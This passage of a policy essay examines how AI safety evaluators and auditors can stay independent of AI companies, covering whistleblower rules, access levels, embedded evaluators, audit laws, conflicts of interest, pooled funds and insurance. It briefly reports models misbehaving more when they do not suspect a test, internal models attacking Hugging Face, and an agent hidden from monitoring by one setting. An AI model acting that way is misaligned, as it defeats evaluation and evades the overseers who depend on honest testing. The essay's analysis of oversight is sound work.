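| How a model behaved in a test or an incident | Yes, within the agreed scope | With approval | With approval |
| Excerpts from a model's written reasoning | Yes, on company systems | With approval and sensitive details removed | With approval and sensitive details removed |
| Design of an unreleased model | Only if the evaluation needs it and security staff agree | No | Only in talks the committee has approved |
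| A serious danger that managers have refused to address | Yes, after telling the committee | No | No |

For questions the table doesn't cover, the employee would ask a named person, who must answer in writing within one working day. The company should also provide an approved messaging app that keeps records, because disappearing messages leave the employer without evidence and an innocent employee without the best proof of what they said. If the company needs to examine someone's private phone, an outside lawyer should do it and pass on only what concerns the alleged breach. Otherwise, managers could use a leak inquiry to find out who has been talking to evaluators. These rules would have to preserve every employee's legal right to contact the authorities.

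Finally, any protected employee could attach a signed dissent to a model's safety assessment before release. Managers couldn't edit it. The committee would have to read it before the release went ahead and reply in writing within two weeks, and any evaluator working inside the company at the time could see both documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had a formal process for employees who disagree with its safety decisions. A recorded dissent also helps the company show later that it considered the objection. Employees might file dissents to protect themselves from dismissal, so the committee should judge any alleged breach without regard to what the person has filed.

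### Would it have helped in October?

If OpenAI is right that the researchers repeatedly gave an outsider secret details of its model designs, these protections would have delayed their dismissals by about four weeks. The company would still have cut off their access at once, and the committee would have agreed to the dismissals after seeing the evidence. At a salary of $500,000 a year each, the delay would have cost about $115,000 in total. In return, OpenAI could have said that people independent of its management had checked the evidence, without revealing the secrets. Its remaining safety staff would also have known which rule to follow.

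If the researchers are right, Korbak would have kept his job unless OpenAI could identify something he told METR that lay outside the agreed scope. Wang's case would have depended largely on whether certain records exist, such as her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive. In Balesni's case, the committee could have asked the board members whether they knew what he was doing. Someone without much legal skill could make these checks, provided they had access to the evidence and no reason to prefer one answer.

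In the messiest case, the rules were unclear and both sides acted on reasonable readings of them. The committee could then have chosen a warning or a change of duties. The disclosure table would matter more than the committee, since a clear answer in July might have prevented the argument in October. But trust can break down even when nobody has done anything wrong. A committee that keeps a researcher employed still can't make colleagues copy her into their emails, and some researchers who won their cases would probably leave within months.

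The design also doesn't cover hiring. Pakistan's presidents influenced the courts by choosing sympathetic judges, and an AI company could similarly fill its safety team with people who would never file a dissent. It could also assign sensitive tests to staff outside the protected group. An independent committee might notice if it saw who got which work, but it would rely on the company for that information as well.

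A company could adopt all of this by contract, without legislation. It has some reason to do so, because researchers with many job offers may prefer an employer that can't dismiss them for reporting bad news. OpenAI has said that it strongly agrees with the three researchers' recommendations, including the one on openness with outside safety groups. The contract should let employees enforce its promises in court, because a promise that management can withdraw protects employees little in a dispute. The attorneys general who negotiated the powers of OpenAI's committee could also ask for a vote on dismissals.

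## How can outside evaluators stay independent when the company controls access?

An AI company can decline to invite an outside evaluator back, even though it can't fire one. Kalkar and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as one in which the company largely decides what to test, who tests it, who pays, what the public learns and how to interpret the results. The company also sets the deadline. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

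Evaluators' rules solve only part of this problem. METR refuses money from AI companies, and Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, but both need a company's permission to see anything confidential, and the company can attach conditions. In October 2026 METR reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but the public sees only the reviews that companies allow, so it can't tell how often they use such a veto.

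### How much should an evaluator see?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to clarify the term by describing access in terms of the model itself, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal calculations and train it further. Companies give evaluators anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days.

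| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A model with a step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers deleted the parts of the model's reasoning that raised the possibility of a test, its rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator who couldn't edit the reasoning might have missed nearly half of that misbehavior. Apollo has an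 interest in arguing for wider access, and the experiment covered one model. But when Anthropic's own researchers suppressed a model's internal signs of suspecting a test, some kinds of misbehavior also became more common.

Apollo and AVERI propose a rule called access parity. If a company's own testers used some form of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. Unlike a fixed list of requirements, this rule would stay current as testing methods change. It would help outside evaluators less when the company's own testing is poor.

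Deeper access also creates risks for the company. An evaluator could leak the company's designs or carry what it learned to a competitor it also evaluates. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with secure rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, as other industries do. Many of these precautions are easier to take if the evaluator works in the company's offices.

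### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 strengthened the case for embedded evaluators. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a finished model could not have caught the attack, because it happened much earlier in development.

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices and would report incidents. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic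 says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard of independence. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. A consulting firm that makes money when its clients use Claude has a reason to avoid alarming them about it, even if none of its evaluators own Anthropic shares.

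On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Under the terms they have disclosed, Apollo and Transluce get much narrower access than an employee has.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
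| Subject | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior |
| Access | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past tests |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for trade secrets and other non-public information |
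| Other limits on publication | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR has more freedom than Goodfire to choose what it works on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities while looking for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

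Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an employee worried about a manager probably won't raise the concern that way.

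OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company didn't have to invite anyone, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the program for these reasons but says it doesn't fulfill Altman's promise.

### What can they publish?

Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Some delay is reasonable. People who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker time to fix them before criminals can use them. But they usually set a deadline, and without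 one a company could keep a finding quiet for as long as it claimed to be working on a fix.

Apollo's agreement is stricter about what employees tell its team. Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes. But employees often know things that aren't written down, and a company may not want to confirm the most embarrassing of them. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

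A more serious gap in Transluce's agreement is that Transluce couldn't tell the public if it found behavior like the attack on Hugging Face in a model that OpenAI used only internally. It could tell the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive an unredacted report. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, and finding such problems early is a main reason to put evaluators inside the company.

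In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control, with the company having only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The company would give a specific reason whenever it refused access. Evaluators would say whether redactions affected their conclusions, and they could take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and eventually to a government body.

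Both Apollo and Transluce won the right to describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined. This right may already be useful. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account of how OpenAI had narrowed the work. Nightingale's researchers said the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI could still refuse to renew the pilot, but the public would have some idea why.

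### Does working inside make evaluators more dependent?

Embedded evaluators can find things that outsiders can't. One person from METR discovered in just three weeks that a single setting could hide an agent from Anthropic's monitoring. But embedded evaluators depend on the company for their desks, computers and daily conversations. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work there. Screening them for security risks and conflicts of interest is sensible, but OpenAI could use the same power to exclude a known critic.

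Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it supervised banks. His 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and one person he interviewed described seeing capture set in within weeks. This evidence comes from interviews at one institution, so it can't show how common the problem is. But embedded AI evaluators lack the legal powers and government salaries that those supervisors had.

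There is more evidence so far for the benefits of embedding evaluators in companies than for the risks. METR's two short investigations found important problems, and nobody has yet measured capture among AI evaluators. But the risks would take longer to appear. A three-week visit gives an evaluator little time to become loyal to the company or forget what seemed strange at first, as might happen over three years.

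Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that evaluators who work with a single company move on after a set period. If their terms overlapped, a new evaluator could learn the systems from the old one. The company could also host two organizations at once and let neither see the other's draft conclusions, which would make it harder to influence both without anyone noticing.

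### Who picks and pays the auditor under the new laws?

A company that gives an evaluator access can usually withdraw it. Legislators have started to write rules for AI auditors, but most of these rules let the company choose its auditor. The table uses the descriptions by Kalkar and colleagues, with details from Charnock and colleagues and from AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

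| Law or proposal | Status | Is an audit required? | Who approves auditors? | Who picks and pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large frontier developers | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | The developer hires the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency | Usually the company that wants the audit |
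| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The same agency keeps the register | Left to the parties |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, a voluntary pilot | The consumer protection department, for up to five organizations | Usually the company |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Yes, twice a year for the largest developers | The Commerce Department | Usually the developer |
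| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year for frontier models | The Commerce Department's AI testing center | Usually the developer |

AI Frontiers says that SB 813 failed, while Kalkar and colleagues list it as enacted. They seem to be describing different versions. The AI Frontiers version would have protected certified companies from some lawsuits and put the attorney general in charge of accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe a version that puts a different agency in charge, and they mention no protection from lawsuits.

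Illinois has the strongest requirement already in law, because a large developer can't avoid an audit. The auditor must be financially independent, which rules out one who owns part of the company. But the law requires the developer to "annually retain a third party", so an auditor who wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to please the developer as the auditors in Gujarat had to please their clients before the reform there. A court or regulator might interpret "financially independent" strictly enough to limit this problem, but audits don't start until 2028.

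Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for certification, since it can help them in a civil case. That could attract careful companies, but it could also reward an organization that certifies almost anyone.

The federal proposals would make auditors dependent on the government, because they would need a license from the Commerce Department. The White House reportedly pushed out the new director of the department's AI center after four days. If officials could easily revoke a license, they could pressure an auditor whose findings embarrassed the government. Kalkar and colleagues say the body that approves auditors shouldn't conduct evaluations itself, because that would create a conflict of interest. The Great American AI Act would assign the approval of auditors to a center that already tests models.

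### Rules on shares, jobs and other conflicts

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, including enough technical access for the question under study. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it also requires evaluators to step aside if they or a close family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

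Brundage and colleagues propose broader protections for audits of frontier companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favorable auditor. People would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

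These rules deal well with the simplest conflicts, such as an evaluator whose shares would lose value after an honest report. But AEF-1's rule, at least as summarized, covers only shares in the company under evaluation. An evaluator with $500,000 of a competitor's shares might profit from an unfair report, so they should step aside too.

Rules about individual evaluators can also miss conflicts of interest at the organization they work for. A nonprofit might depend on a donor who became rich from AI shares. A startup might hope that the company it evaluates will buy it. This is plausible, since OpenAI was reportedly interested in buying Goodfire, though Goodfire said no. An evaluation organization should therefore disclose its largest donors, customers and investors, and any recent offer to buy it. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid it from selling advice to the companies it evaluates.

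Stricter conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer people to do evaluations. When few experts are available, an evaluator with a small conflict may be better than no evaluator, as long as someone without the conflict makes the final judgment.

### Shared friends and a shared outlook

Rules about owning shares can't stop evaluators from liking the people they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology that "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups could produce an intellectual "monoculture". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

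Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet an auditor's standard of independence, METR itself would probably have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

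Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and no code of conduct for evaluators would change that. His argument about friendship is harder to judge. METR has published unflattering findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI, and NPR notes that a November report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field. Friendship evidently doesn't stop METR from publishing bad news, but we can't tell from its record whether it softened some findings or never thought to look for others.

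A shared outlook may be a bigger problem than friendship because it affects which questions evaluators ask. If company staff and evaluators both worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control, they may overlook more ordinary harms, such as unfair decisions about job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues think the new laws have this bias too, since most of the audits they require cover only catastrophic risks. Evaluators could also become too alarmed if they share the companies' mistaken view of the danger.

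Organizations could require evaluators to disclose close friendships and to step aside if they have dated or lived with someone whose work they would judge. They could also add people from other fields to each team, such as a former aviation inspector, who may know little about AI but can recognize a safety team that never objects.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a direct test of evaluators' skill, borrowed from forensic laboratories. The tester slips simulated cases into an evaluator's ordinary work without saying which ones they are. For example, the tester could plant ten known flaws in the monitoring records of each of two companies. If a team reports nine flaws at the company where it has no friends and five at the company where it has many, there is reason to check whether its friendships affected its reporting. The test would need repeating, since the second set of flaws might have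 been harder to find.

### A fund that companies can't control

In Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned the auditors, who were paid from a central pool. Koivula and Tlaie proposed a similar fund for AI in 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. A company that spent $60 billion would pay $30 million. Five such companies would provide $150 million a year, nearly twice the budget of UK AISI.

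Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it. But the forum is the industry's own association, and a company could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory by law. Several of them work for evaluation organizations that might receive money from such a fund, but their design does take the choice of evaluator away from the companies:

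- An administrator collects the fees, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms assigns the work.
- Evaluators apply by submitting a plan of what they will test, how, and what access they need. The committee considers quality first and compares prices only among good plans.
- A company can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but it can't pick the replacement.
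- Evaluators receive payment for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they find.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can block them.

Part of this design comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board, and those companies and securities brokers must pay its fees or face legal action.

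The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the PCAOB's fees pay for inspecting auditors, not for the audits themselves. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Even so, some evidence suggests that inspections help. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not, all with foreign clients listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result supports checking AI auditors' work regardless of who pays them.

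Companies can also target their inspectors. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. Some of it came from former PCAOB employees KPMG had hired. An AI fund would need to make its staff wait before joining AI companies and keep its plans for repeat tests secret.

The PCAOB isn't well protected from politicians either. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the SEC could remove PCAOB board members only for specified reasons, and the president can now probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a president who wanted gentler audits might be able to replace both the commissioners and the board.

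A private trust helps protect the independence of Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into the trust, which is irrevocable, so Meta couldn't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The trust, rather than Meta, also holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract unless a separate group of trustees agrees.

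That protects an evaluator much better than a six-week agreement does, and an AI company could set up such a trust without waiting for a law. But the board depends on Meta to refill the trust. The board's members may become more careful as the money runs down, as judges do when reappointment approaches. A company could reduce that pressure by adding money every year so that the trust always held enough for the next five years. If the company stopped paying, the evaluators would still have five years to publish what they found.

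### When the evaluator can't tell

Even when a fund pays the evaluator, the company can still withhold what the evaluator needs. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority settle disputes about access. They would also make "insufficient evidence" a valid finding alongside pass and fail, so that a company couldn't pass by hiding information.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a "disclaimer of opinion", and the SEC generally won't accept a company's accounts with a disclaimer attached. AI evaluators can already issue a similar statement, but it may have no consequences for the company.

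Suppose a damaging finding would cost a company $200 million in delays and lost sales, and the company privately estimates a 50% chance that a full evaluation would produce one. Granting access then has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company will grant it only if refusing would cost more.

| Company's estimate of a damaging finding | Expected cost of granting access | If "insufficient evidence" costs nothing | If it costs $120 million | If it costs $200 million |
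|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 million | Refuses | Grants access | Grants access |
| 50% | $100 million | Refuses | Grants access | Grants access |
| 90% | $180 million | Refuses | Refuses | Grants access |

When a finding of "insufficient evidence" has no consequences, every company in the table refuses access. When it costs a company $120 million, only the company with the most to hide refuses, so its refusal is informative. For evaluators to get access to the most dangerous models, "insufficient evidence" has to cost a company nearly as much as a damaging finding.

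The invented figures leave out honest reasons to refuse access. A company with a safe model might fear that an evaluator would leak its designs. An arbitrator could offer a more secure form of access and treat the refusal as suspicious only if the company turned that down too. Some evidence may also not exist, so when evidence is missing, an evaluator should say whether the company withheld it or nobody ever collected it.

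Someone has to penalize companies that refuse evaluators access, and current proposals may not do so. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. A finding of "insufficient evidence" presumably wouldn't trigger action, so a company might do better by refusing access than by letting an evaluator find the danger.

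### Would insurers be better referees?

Supporters of licensed private evaluators, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, argue that government rules can't keep up with AI and that competing private organizations would set better standards. AI Frontiers objects that these evaluators would compete for developers' business. A developer would probably choose the evaluator most likely to pass it, as issuers could with credit rating agencies. A strict evaluator would lose customers until it relaxed its standards or closed.

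AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a danger would lose its own money, whereas a lenient evaluator loses money only if somebody exposes and punishes the mistake. An insurer could also refuse to cover a company that wouldn't give its inspectors access. "Insufficient evidence" would then cost the company money without a regulator having to set the amount.

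The weakness of this plan is that an insurer can lose only what it has promised to pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and the policy covers $5 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year for society but only $5 million for the insurer. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would save society $250 million a year, so it is worth buying. But it would save the insurer only $2.5 million a year, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it.

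Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurance in the long run, but they warn that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global and affect many customers at once. They also think insurance would require strong liability laws, since an insurer pays nothing if the developer isn't legally responsible. Some insurers seem reluctant to take part. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked governments to decide whether policies can exclude AI risks.

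Supporters could reply that nuclear power had a similar problem. American nuclear plants carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, and all reactor operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a legal limit. If AI companies had to share one another's losses, each would have a reason to want its competitors inspected properly. But there are far fewer frontier AI companies than reactors, and the worst AI disasters could cost more than those companies could pay together.

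Insurance is therefore more promising for moderate harms, such as a break-in that costs other companies $2 billion, than for catastrophes. It could also work alongside a pooled fund, with insurers using the fund's evaluations to set their prices. But an insurer has no reason of its own to publish what it learns. It might raise a company's premium or quietly refuse to renew the policy while the public kept using the model. A law that relied on insurance would therefore also have to require insurers to report serious dangers.
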